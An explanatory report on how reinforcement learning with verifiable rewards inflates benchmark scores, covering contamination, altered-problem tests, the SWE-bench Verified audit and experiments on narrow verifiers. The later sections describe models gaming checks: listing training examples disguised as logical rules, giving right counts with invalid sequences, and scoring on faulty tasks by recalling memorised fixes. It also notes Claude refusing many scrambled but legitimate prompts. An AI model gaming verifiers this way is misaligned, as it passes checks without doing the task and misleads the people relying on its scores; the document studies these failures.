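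On GSM8K, the base model already formatted its answers well, so fine-tuning didn't help, and GRPO raised the score by 5 points. With 1,319 problems, the standard error of each score is about 1 point, and the gain held up across four training seeds. This gain is a much better estimate of what reinforcement learning added, though it may not all come from better reasoning. In a separate test on true theorems, the base model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict on 62% of items. If it also ran out on some benchmark problems, part of the gain came from shorter solutions.

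The paper's discussion section still cites the full 52-point gain as among the strongest evidence that practice in disproving statements improves general mathematical reasoning. The 10 points that GRPO added on MATH-500 and the 5 it added on GSM8K support a more modest version of that claim.

A model that has learned to box its answers will also box them on new problems, so format gains are not score inflation and altered problems can't detect them. The way to detect them is to test the base model with a prompt that suits it, as the experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's chat format showed.

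### What can an altered problem detect?

In the earlier problem about perfect nth powers, changing 2^24 to 2^36 changes the answer from 7 to 8, because 36 has eight divisors greater than 1. A model that recalls the old answer now fails, but a template that counts the exponent's divisors greater than 1 still works. For 4^24, the template gives 7 again, but the correct answer is 9 because 4^24 = 2^48.

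A small change to a problem can reveal that a model is recalling the answer, but it can miss a model that is applying a memorized solution template. The change must make the old method fail to detect the template too. A newly written exam can detect both, and a problem that nobody has solved rules out recall of the answer. But new exams also differ from old ones in topics and difficulty.

### Gains on a newer exam

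AIME 2025 is newer than the starting models in the comparison by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The table shows how much the average score over ten runs on each exam rose with further training, in percentage points.

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 |
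| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the lower scores on AIME 2025 as overfitting. The scores alone can't establish this, because even without reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 20.7% on the older exam and only 8.7% on AIME 2025. The newer exam may be harder, and the model has partly memorized the older one. Comparing gains over the base model, rather than raw scores, only partly corrects for this.

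One way to allow for difficulty is to assume that training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on both exams. Oat-Zero's 7.3-point gain on AIME 2024 would then predict a 3.7-point gain on AIME 2025, and LIMR's 10.0-point gain would predict 5.2. The actual results were about 4 and 6 points lower than predicted. These shortfalls suggest inflation, but each amounts to only one or two problems out of 30, so neither is strong evidence alone.

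DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero kept nearly all of their gains, so reinforcement learning doesn't always overfit to the older exam. Models fine-tuned on written solutions generally kept theirs too. OpenThinker, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, beat Qwen's own conversational model by 18.2 points on the 2024 exam and 18.7 on the 2025 one. Hochlehnert and colleagues count such results in favour of supervised training over reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek-R1 learned to write those solutions largely through reinforcement learning, so the results also suggest that some of what RLVR teaches carries over to the newer exam.

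### Early tests with changed numbers

Changing the numbers in a problem keeps its topic and usually its method. GSM-Symbolic (2024) popularized this approach. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, and reported lower scores across 25 models. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), adding one clause that seemed relevant but wasn't cut accuracy by up to 65%. Other tests include GSM1k (2024), a newly written set in the style of GSM8K, and MATH-Perturb (2025), which compares simple and hard alterations of competition problems. The models tested are now old, but the statistical lessons still apply.

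Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main GSM-Symbolic test with 20 of the original models. Their analysis gave each of the 100 underlying problems its own difficulty, because the 50 variants of a problem are not independent evidence. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the original problems, which accounted for the change in four of those eight models. With only 100 underlying problems, the analysis could easily have missed small real drops, so it doesn't show that the other models were unaffected.

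### Competition problems with new numbers

In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) applied the approach to AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. They replaced fixed numbers with variables, set the permitted values, and worked out a formula for each answer by hand. In one problem, two cyclists leave cities 45 miles apart and ride towards each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour, meeting 27 miles from the first city. The variants change the speeds but keep their sum at 30. For example, speeds of 10 and 20 give an answer of 15 miles.

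Yao and colleagues managed this for 37 of the 40 AMC problems, 24 of the 30 from AIME 2024 and 25 of the 30 from AIME 2025, with up to five variants each. The totals for the AIME sets suggest that the remaining problems stayed in the test unchanged. The loose score is the average accuracy over the variants. The strict score, which they recommend, counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every variant right.

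| Model | AIME 2024 | Variants, loose | Variants, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before RLVR | 10.8% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 34.0% | 22.3% | 12.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 41.5% | 39.0% | 23.9% |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 40.8% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 51.7% | 50.9% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86.8% | 82.3% | 73.7% |
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 91.8% | 89.0% | 78.1% |

The abstract of *VAR-MATH* cites average declines of 47.9% on AMC 2023, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025 as evidence that some reinforcement learning relies on superficial patterns. These are relative declines from the ordinary score to the strict score. They match the average over the six 7-billion-parameter models, one of which is the base model with no reinforcement learning. For the other five, the loose score fell by an average of 10.5%, 14.1% and 10.3%.

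### Why a strict score falls without memorisation

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a problem, whatever numbers it contains. Under the strict score, the model answers each of five variants once, and the problem counts as solved only if all five answers are right. If the answers are independent, the chance of that is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The model appears to lose 59% of its accuracy, although changing the numbers made no difference. The strict score would be 3% if the chance on each variant were 50%, and 77% if it were 95%.

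How far the score falls depends on how success is spread over the problems. A model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest would keep a strict score of 80%. Real models are less consistent. Light-R1-7B-DS scored 40.8% on the original AIME 2024 problems and 40.6% on the variants, so changing the numbers had almost no effect on its average. Its strict score was still 42% lower than its original score, and almost all of that fall comes from requiring several right answers instead of one.

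A fair control would also require five right answers in a row on the original problem. Any further drop in the score on the altered versions would come from the new numbers. Yao and colleagues are right that consistency matters, since a person who relies on a model needs it to be right every time. The strict score measures this reliability well, but a low score is weak evidence of memorisation.

### How much of the gain carries over?

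Score inflation is about gains, so it is useful to compare how much a trained model improves on the original problems and on the variants. The table below shows these gains in percentage points, calculated by subtracting the base models' scores from the trained models' scores in Yao and colleagues' results. Each cell gives the gain on the original exam, then the gain in the loose score.

| Trained model | Base model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
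|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.7 / 31.7 | 23.2 / 14.4 | 4.4 / 5.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.5 / 29.5 | 13.0 / 12.5 | 7.7 / 8.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 58.9 / 58.3 | 42.9 / 43.0 | 33.8 / 29.4 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 53.3 / 46.5 | 46.8 / 39.0 | 23.0 / 22.4 |

The gains on the variants add up to 94% of the gains on the originals. Oat-Zero had the largest shortfall, on AIME 2024, where about 9 of the 23 points it gained did not carry over. This is consistent with its poor result on the newer exam and with the evidence that its base model had seen some AIME 2024 problems. In each of the other eleven comparisons, at least 83% of the gain carried over.

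This is good evidence against most of the gain coming from recalled answers to problems with particular numbers. It doesn't show that 94% of the gain is better reasoning, because format gains also persist and many solution templates still work when the numbers change. Earlier contamination can also hide inflation by raising the base model's starting score. On AMC 2023, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell from 36.9% to 22.7% when the numbers changed, a larger relative drop than for any of the trained models.

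How researchers test the base model can affect a reported gain more than changing the numbers in the problems does. Yao and colleagues measured a 23.2-point gain for Oat-Zero on the original AIME 2024, but Hochlehnert and colleagues, who tuned the sampling settings for each model, measured a gain of only 7.3 points. Most of the difference comes from the base model, which scored 10.8% in Yao's tests and 20.7% in Hochlehnert's.

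The variants themselves are not always equivalent to the originals:

- One AMC problem asks for a sum that alternately adds and subtracts cubes up to 18³. Its variants run to as high as 38³, so they are never shorter than the original and can have more than twice as many terms.
- In another, the original answer is 36, but the permitted values lead to answers as large as 392.
- A problem about the angle between two lines has the answer 45 degrees in every variant, so a model that remembers "45" would pass them all.

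Altered problems overstate inflation if their arithmetic is harder than the original's, and they hide it if their answers stay the same. When the problems were altered, the leading models of 2025 lost 3 to 5 points on the loose score for AIME 2024 and 6 to 7 points for AIME 2025. If recall were the main cause, we would expect a larger loss on the older exam. This hints that harder variants explain some of the loss, although the models came out after both exams and could have seen either.

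### Tests on models from 2026

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and five open models on AIME 2024 and 2025. They scrambled the text of the problems but kept the numbers, conditions and answers. For example, they reversed the word order, mixed two problems word by word, or wrote the text around the edge of a rectangle. Each prompt explained how to recover the original.

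The frontier models kept most of their accuracy, except that Claude refused many of the scrambled prompts. The open models did much worse, with average accuracy losses of up to 54% across the alterations and 100% on some of them. Decoding the text uses tokens, and a response that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as a failure, so these losses don't necessarily reflect memorisation.

The frontier models' success is just as ambiguous. They evidently don't depend on the exact appearance of a familiar prompt, but a model that reconstructs the original problem can then recall its answer, which hasn't changed. This test therefore can't replace a test with new numbers, let alone one in which the old method fails.

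*GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) covers a wider range of changes, though it uses grade-school problems in Bangla and mostly open models, including Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. The best models scored above 85% when numbers were substituted, but scores ranged from 6.6% to 31.8% on a category called critical thinking. In the English GSM-Plus benchmark, problems in this category are missing a fact needed for the solution, and the correct response is to point out the omission. *GSM-Plus-BN* attributes the low scores to a lack of basic reasoning ability, but a strong habit of always giving an answer would have the same effect, and a reward that accepts only final answers does not discourage that habit.

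### The SWE-bench Verified audit

Programming benchmarks replace the answer key with tests, which can be wrong in more ways. In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, a model must fix a real issue in an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI selected these tasks with the help of software engineers in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

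The audit covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Many tests require details that are missing from the task description. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails. Other tests check for features that aren't in the description.

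These faults lower scores. If a model could pass none of the 82 tasks, its score could not exceed 84%, even if every other task were sound. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so little room remained for legitimate gains.

Contamination raises scores most on these faulty tasks, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce details the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not clearly request, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the project might have added this parameter around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the six months of progress, but some of the successes may have been good guesses, and earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

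To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, which is convincing evidence that those tasks were in their training data. But the published examples don't show how many tasks each model had memorized, so they can't be used to estimate how many points contamination added to the scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may also have a strategic interest here, since contamination can raise its rivals' scores. That is a reason for caution about the company's broad conclusion, though outsiders can check the faulty tests themselves.

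OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, and others demand details that a model has to guess or remember. Frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% score must come from broken ones.

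## Does a narrower check produce more shortcuts?

Comparing benchmarks is a poor way to tell whether narrower rewards produce more shortcuts, because benchmarks with different checks also contain different problems. A better test keeps the task, the model and the training algorithm fixed and changes only what the verifier checks. In the few experiments of this kind, rewards that covered less of the solution generally led to more shortcuts. The number of possible answers had less effect on shortcuts than the odds of a lucky guess would suggest. None of these experiments tested whether training on a narrow range of problems has a similar effect.

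### Checking a count or a whole sequence

In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of puzzle whose full solutions a program can check. In one, activity scheduling, the model must choose as many activities as possible without overlap. The standard method sorts the activities by end time, then repeatedly takes the next one that doesn't overlap with those already chosen. The table shows this method applied to five activities.

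| Activity | Start | End | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 04:48 | 06:14 | Yes |
| 1 | 06:09 | 07:24 | No, overlaps with 5 |
| 2 | 07:13 | 08:23 | Yes |
| 3 | 07:29 | 09:28 | No, overlaps with 2 |
| 4 | 08:24 | 10:18 | Yes |

The model must report both the sequence (5, 2, 4) and the count (3).

The other puzzle asks for the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the solution is rows 3, 4 and 5 (335, 452, 606), so the count is again 3.

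Every puzzle had 5 to 16 rows and exactly one best solution. The test puzzles had lengths that did not occur in training. Alam and Rastogi compared five rewards, training with GRPO with eight rollouts per puzzle and no KL penalty.

| Reward | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|
| Answer only | The count |
| Answer and format (subsequence only) | The count, for 90% of the reward, and the required layout, for 10% |
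| Exact sequence | The whole sequence |
| Prefix | The share of the sequence that is right before the first mistake, less 0.1 if the length is wrong |
| Sorting (scheduling only) | The order in which the model sorts all the activities by end time |

Suppose a model answers the scheduling example with the sequence 5, 2, 3 and the count 3. Activities 2 and 3 overlap, so the schedule is invalid. The response still earns the full answer-only reward because the count is right. It earns 0.67 under the prefix reward and nothing under the exact-sequence reward.

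In testing, each model generated 256 responses per puzzle, and the most common count and the most common sequence were checked separately for correctness.

| Puzzle and model | Count right | Sequence right |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, untrained | 24% | 0.4% |
| Scheduling, answer only | 68% | 34% |
| Scheduling, exact sequence | 74% | 72% |
| Scheduling, prefix | 75% | 71% |
| Subsequence, comparison model | 58% | 8% |
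| Subsequence, exact sequence | 63% | 42% |
| Subsequence, prefix | 70% | 40% |

The paper doesn't name the comparison model for the subsequence task. On scheduling, the same comparison uses the answer-only model (68% and 34%) as its baseline, not the untrained one, so the 58% and 8% probably come from the answer-only model too.

On scheduling, the answer-only model usually gave the wrong sequence on at least half of the puzzles where it usually gave the right count. The model trained with the exact-sequence reward got the count and the sequence right at almost the same rate. The sequence rewards also improved the accuracy of the count, although they did not depend on the line where the model states it.

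The answer-only reward still raised sequence accuracy on scheduling from 0.4% to 34%, even though it checked only the count, not the sequence. The share of puzzles on which at least one of 256 attempts had the right sequence also rose, from about 14% to 64%. The model evidently learned some real scheduling in order to get the count right, so a narrow reward doesn't always favour shortcuts over ability.

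On the subsequence puzzles it came much closer to doing so. After a few updates, the answer-only model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave terse final answers. Its most common count was right more often than the untrained model's, but its sequences were poor. Allowing 256 tries hardly improved its score over a majority vote, so it was giving nearly the same count on every attempt. A model that estimates the length from the general look of the numbers would be expected to behave this way.

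The answer-and-format reward kept the responses long, but accuracy ended up about the same. Nearly all of these responses contained Python code, compared with 35% before training, but the model did not work through the code to get its answer. A long response therefore does not prove that the model has solved the puzzle.

### Are the counts guesses from surface features?

To find out how the models arrived at their counts, Alam and Rastogi tried to predict each model's count from properties of the input, such as the number of rows, the longest unbroken rise and the results of a few quick approximate methods. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They measured fit with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for prediction no better than always guessing the average.

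R² was −0.002 for the untrained model and 0.74 for the answer-only model, which the paper interprets as a sign that training had strengthened systematic rules of thumb. But R² was even higher for the models trained on exact sequences (0.78) and prefixes (0.84), which found the right sequence far more often. Several of the input properties are rough estimates of the true length, so a model that always gave the correct count would be predictable too. The analysis shows that training made the counts more systematic, but the gap between counts and sequences is better evidence of shortcuts.

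The comparison of rewards also has a confound. Checking the sequence covers more of the solution than checking the count, but it also makes a lucky guess much less likely, because a puzzle with ten rows has at most ten possible counts and 1,023 possible selections of rows. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

### Rewarding one step of the method

Alam and Rastogi's sorting reward reduced accuracy the most. It checked only whether the activities were in sorted order, which is a step of the method rather than the result. The model wrote out the sorted list and never removed the overlaps, so accuracy fell to nearly zero for both counts and sequences. Lucky guesses can't explain this, since ten activities can be put in about 3.6 million orders.

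An equal mixture of the sorting, answer and sequence rewards did as well as the sequence reward alone, so rewarding the sorting step did no lasting harm as long as the result was also rewarded. A model trained first with the sorting reward for 10 updates could still recover under the answer-only reward. After 20 updates it struggled, and after 30 it made no progress even on the training puzzles, probably because none of the eight rollouts had the right count by then, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce.

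Most responses from the models that scheduled well began with what looked like a sorted list. The list was completely correct for only 2% of puzzles, although the final sequence was usually right for more than 70%. A program extracted these lists from free text and counted any list it couldn't read as wrong, so 2% is probably too low. Still, the written lists can't usually have produced the schedules, and a verifier that required a correct list would have rejected many correct solutions.

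These results come from small puzzles and mostly from one model. Alam and Rastogi also trained Llama-3.1-8B and saw similar trends, but they used only the answer-only reward, so they have not shown that a sequence reward helps other model families. They report no repeated training runs. One figure must also be wrong, because they report that the models' most common sequence was right on 72% of scheduling puzzles, but that at least one of 256 attempts had the right sequence on only about 60%.

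### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

A cleaner experiment changes the verifier but keeps the model's task the same. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called SLR-Bench. The model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a logical rule that explains the difference. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A good answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

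Many differently worded rules can be correct, so the usual verifier runs the model's rule on the given trains and checks the labels. But a model can also pass by writing that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound. Unlike most false positives in mathematics, this answer is itself wrong, because the task was to find a rule and it only repeats the examples.

The renaming test catches this by changing the names of the trains and cars but not the colours. For example, train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2. The same answer then has to label the renamed trains. The rule about red cars still works because t1 has a red car, but the list fails because it mentions only train0 and train1. An answer that passes the ordinary check but fails after renaming counts as a shortcut.

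The renaming test finds only shortcuts that depend on names, so the true number of shortcuts could be higher. For example, a long rule that identified each eastbound train by its exact combination of cars and colours would pass the test but fail on new trains.

To test whether the verifier causes the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on these tasks. They rewarded one copy using the ordinary label check and the other using the renaming check, and kept the rest of the setup the same. They scored both copies with both checks throughout about 500 training steps.

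In the run with the label check, the score on that check and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The label-check score then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. If each response scores either 0 or 10, about 35% of responses were by then passing only because of a shortcut. In the run with the renaming check, the gap stayed close to zero.

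This is the most direct evidence that an incomplete check can create shortcuts. A logical rule can take countless forms, so blind guessing has almost no chance of success, and the shortcut came entirely from what the check left out. True performance levelled off but did not fall, so this is the weaker kind of Goodhart effect. However, the evidence comes from only one run with each verifier, on one small model and one kind of task.

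### Shortcuts in released models

Helff and colleagues also gave released models 1,000 SLR-Bench tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. Each model answered every task once. The table shows how many of the hardest tasks each model solved with a rule that still worked after renaming, and how many shortcuts it produced overall.

| Model | Hardest tasks solved | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
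| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0% | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Effort is a setting for how long the model reasons before answering. GPT-5-mini found more real rules at higher effort, roughly 550 at low, 680 at medium and 800 at high. It also produced more shortcuts, which made up none of its accepted answers at low effort, about 5% at medium and 9% at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that the model may use the extra computation to discover and exploit shortcuts. A simpler possibility is that a model with more time detects that its rule doesn't work and lists the examples instead.

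Models took far more shortcuts on harder problems, with 40 across all models on the easier half of the benchmark and 458 on the harder half. (The paper's detailed table gives 41 and 459, and 83 instead of 84 for GPT-5-mini at high effort.) GPT-5-nano accounts for nearly three quarters of the total, but the pattern doesn't depend on it, since the split without it is 4 to 128. The pattern also matches the results in mathematics, where flawed solutions make up a larger share of the correct answers on problems a model rarely solves.

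Some shortcuts were plain lists. Others looked like rules but named particular cars, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or car10_1". Helff and colleagues consider this a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. The outputs alone can't establish that, because the task asks for a rule, and a model that hasn't found one may just be putting its list into the requested form.

### Had the models with shortcuts been trained with RLVR?

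Helff and colleagues report that shortcuts appeared only in models trained with RLVR. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from the controlled experiment, partly because the training history of several models is uncertain. They mark the training labels for all the OpenAI models as presumed.

The Ministral 3 models are an even greater problem. Helff and colleagues call them reasoning models without RLVR, but Mistral's report, *Ministral 3* (2026), describes a reasoning variant and an instruct variant of each size. Mistral trained the reasoning variants with GRPO on mathematics, code and visual reasoning questions with known answers. It trained the instruct variants on examples and with a model of people's preferences, without that GRPO stage.

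Helff and colleagues don't specify which variant of the Ministral models they tested. If they tested the reasoning variants, the comparison should count them as three more RLVR-trained models that took no shortcuts. If they tested the instruct variants, then none of the models without RLVR was a reasoning model, and the comparison can't separate the effect of RLVR from the effect of reasoning at length.

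The Ministral models also had less opportunity to show shortcuts, because an answer that won't run can't pass either check and only 47% to 61% of their answers were valid logic programs. For every other model, at least 93% were valid.

RLVR doesn't always lead to this shortcut. All three OLMo models were trained with RLVR, but only OLMo-3.1, which had longer reinforcement learning, produced any shortcuts. Helff and colleagues conclude that the further training made the model discover the shortcut. The difference between 13 shortcuts and none is unlikely to be chance, but OLMo-3.1 also solved fewer of the easiest tasks than its predecessor (81% compared with 99%), so listing the examples was not the only thing that changed.

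### How much do lucky guesses matter?

The other part of narrowness that researchers have varied is the number of possible answers. If there are n equally likely answers, the chance that at least one of eight blind guesses is right is

1 − (1 − 1/n)⁸

The table shows this chance and the share of accepted responses that would rest on a guess if the model reasoned soundly 20% of the time and guessed blindly otherwise. The second figure is based on Ye and colleagues' formula.

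| Possible answers | At least one of eight guesses right | Accepted responses that are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 67% |
| 4 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 57% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

In theory, guesses could earn half of the rewards on a hard four-option question but almost none on an AIME problem, which has far more possible answers.

Lucky guesses don't necessarily teach a model to guess, however. On a problem the model can't solve at all, the rewarded guesses look like the penalised ones, so their effects cancel on average, as they do with random rewards. The main harm is noise, because 90% of such problems contribute a meaningless update when there are four options, compared with only 0.8% when there are 1,000 possible answers. Guessing has a clear advantage only when it earns more reward than the reasoning it would replace.

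Models' guesses are also more accurate than random ones. A model that has some access to the answer before it reasons, like the one Mang and colleagues tested, is effectively choosing among far fewer answers than the task nominally allows.

The developers of two reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, responded to the risk by either dropping multiple-choice questions or rewriting them without options, according to Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) does the opposite. It turns open-ended tasks into a choice between two responses, so a blind guess earns the reward half the time.

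### The same questions with two to ten options

Guo and colleagues tested the effect directly, using 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. They made versions with two, four, six and eight options by removing wrong options at random. They trained two small models with GRPO on each version of about 8,000 of the questions and tested them on versions of the remaining 1,413. One model was Qwen2, which they chose over the newer Qwen2.5 because of concerns about contamination.

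Flawed reasoning earned the reward more often when there were fewer options. With two options, 24.1% of responses reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, compared with 9.5% with ten options. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged samples of the models' responses, and people verified its judgments.

The rate fell to about two fifths of its original value. It would have fallen to a fifth if flawed reasoning were equally common in both versions and always ended in a blind guess. But many wrong options are easy to rule out, so a question with ten options may have only a few serious candidates.

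The effect on what the models learned was much smaller. This table shows accuracy on two-option and ten-option tests after training on each version.

| Options in training | Llama-3.1-8B, two-option test | Llama-3.1-8B, ten-option test | Qwen2-7B, two-option test | Qwen2-7B, ten-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 56.2% | 72.2% | 48.6% |
| 6 | 79.6% | 57.9% | 71.2% | 49.7% |
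| 8 | 76.8% | 58.2% | 67.7% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% | 68.7% | 50.1% |

The models trained with two options did worst on the ten-option test but best on the two-option test, so more guessing doesn't simply mean worse learning. Guo and colleagues conclude that training and testing with a similar number of options matters more than having many options, probably because the models adapt to the number they see.

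The Llama model's average score across tests with two, four, six, eight and ten options was 63.1% after training with two options and between 65.5% and 66.1% after training with more. The Qwen model's average showed no trend. The standard error of a single score is about 1.3 points, so training with two options may have lowered Llama's scores somewhat, but there is no sign that training with more than four helped.

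This adaptation can itself inflate scores. Training the Qwen model with two options instead of ten raised its score on the two-option test by 9 points but lowered its score by 3 points when the same questions had ten options. Someone who used only the two-option test would have picked the training method that did worse on the harder, ten-option version.

### Wrong options that are easy to rule out

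The quality of the wrong options can matter as much as their number. Guo and colleagues made two more sets of two-option questions. One set paired the right answer with the wrong option the model chose most often, and the other paired it with the wrong option the model chose least often. A blind guess has a 50% chance of being right in either set.

On the ten-option test, Llama scored 53.2% after training with the tempting wrong options and 49.4% after training with the weak ones. Qwen scored 47.0% and 39.9%, respectively. This 7-point gap is twice the difference between training Qwen with two options and with ten.

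With the weak options, the models also wrote shorter responses, which suggests that they were ruling out the bad option without working out the answer. But the questions also became too easy, and the models soon got all eight rollouts right on many of them. Some of the loss may therefore come from having less to learn from rather than from learning a shortcut.

In a related test, Guo and colleagues trained the same two models on either four-option medical questions or the same questions rewritten to require a short written answer. Averaged over five medical benchmarks, Qwen scored 40.9% after training on the original questions and between 40.4% and 40.9% after training on three kinds of open-ended version. Llama scored 49.4% with the original questions and between 50.5% and 50.9% with the open-ended ones. Four of the five benchmarks are multiple choice, which puts open-ended training at a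 disadvantage, but removing the options raised the average by at most 1.5 points even though it vastly enlarged the set of possible answers.

Replacing weak wrong options with more tempting ones, while keeping the number of options at four, cut the share of responses that earned the reward with flawed reasoning from 26% to 11%. Increasing the number of options from two to ten reduced it by about as much.

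### Why this is not a scaling law

The two runs with the train puzzles show most clearly that what a reward checks can change how many shortcuts a model learns. A scaling law that predicts how fast shortcuts increase as the reward gets narrower would require a common scale of narrowness and measurements of shortcuts at several points along it. Guo and colleagues came closest by using five option counts, but they measured flawed reasoning at only two of them, and test accuracy did not improve steadily across the five.

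A single scale of narrowness may not be possible. The sorting reward was almost impossible to earn by guessing, yet it ruined a model that the easily guessed answer-only reward had improved. Even when the number of possible answers is fixed, a verifier's error rate predicts little on its own. In a tiny multiplication model with 100 possible answers, Li and colleagues measured how the balance between accepted errors and correct answers shifted. They attributed 12% of the variation in that shift to the verifier's error rate and 43% to how many problems shared the same accepted error.

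## Which errors in the check does training exploit?

Almost every check accepts some wrong answers, and researchers disagree about how training affects them. Some argue that the base model already makes the mistakes that the verifier accepts, and that training passes them on without increasing their share of accepted responses (the inheritance account). Others argue that training makes these mistakes increasingly common, because they earn the same reward as correct answers and may be easier to produce (the amplification account).

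The experiments mostly support inheritance when the errors are random or differ from problem to problem, and amplification when one wrong way of answering passes on every problem. Most of the experiments use wrong answers or programs that the check accepts, because these are easier to count than right answers with bad reasoning.

### Random errors slow learning down

Suppose a verifier accepts correct responses at one rate (the true-positive rate, TPR) and wrong ones at another (the false-positive rate, FPR). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the outcome of GRPO training then depends on the sign of

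J = TPR − FPR

a quantity known as Youden's index. A correct response has an expected reward of TPR and a wrong one has FPR. The average GRPO advantage of a correct response is therefore higher by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the share of wrong responses to a problem and η is the learning rate, then

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

If J is positive, wrong responses disappear over the course of training. If J is negative, they replace the correct ones. If J is zero, as with coin-flip rewards, training on average favors neither.

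A verifier that accepts 75% of correct responses and 25% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. Rad and colleagues calculate that training with it takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier but ends at the same accuracy. This estimate fits the middle of training better than the end. With perfect rewards, the share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct responses, the share falls only in proportion to 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors by a factor of 100 then takes 100 times as many steps, compared with 10 times as many under perfect rewards.

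Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding artificial errors to the reward while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured how much random error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with three tests each, and the reward was the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed every test result for all the responses to it with probability p. A reversal flips the sign of each advantage, so the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its correct value. For example, 60% of the signal remains when p is 20%.

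Training without errors raised the average reward on held-out problems from 49% to 89%. With error rates of up to 20%, the final reward was within 1 point of the error-free result. At 30% it was 2 points below that result, and at 40% and above it fell substantially. The small differences are uncertain because the test had only 90 problems. At an error rate of 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

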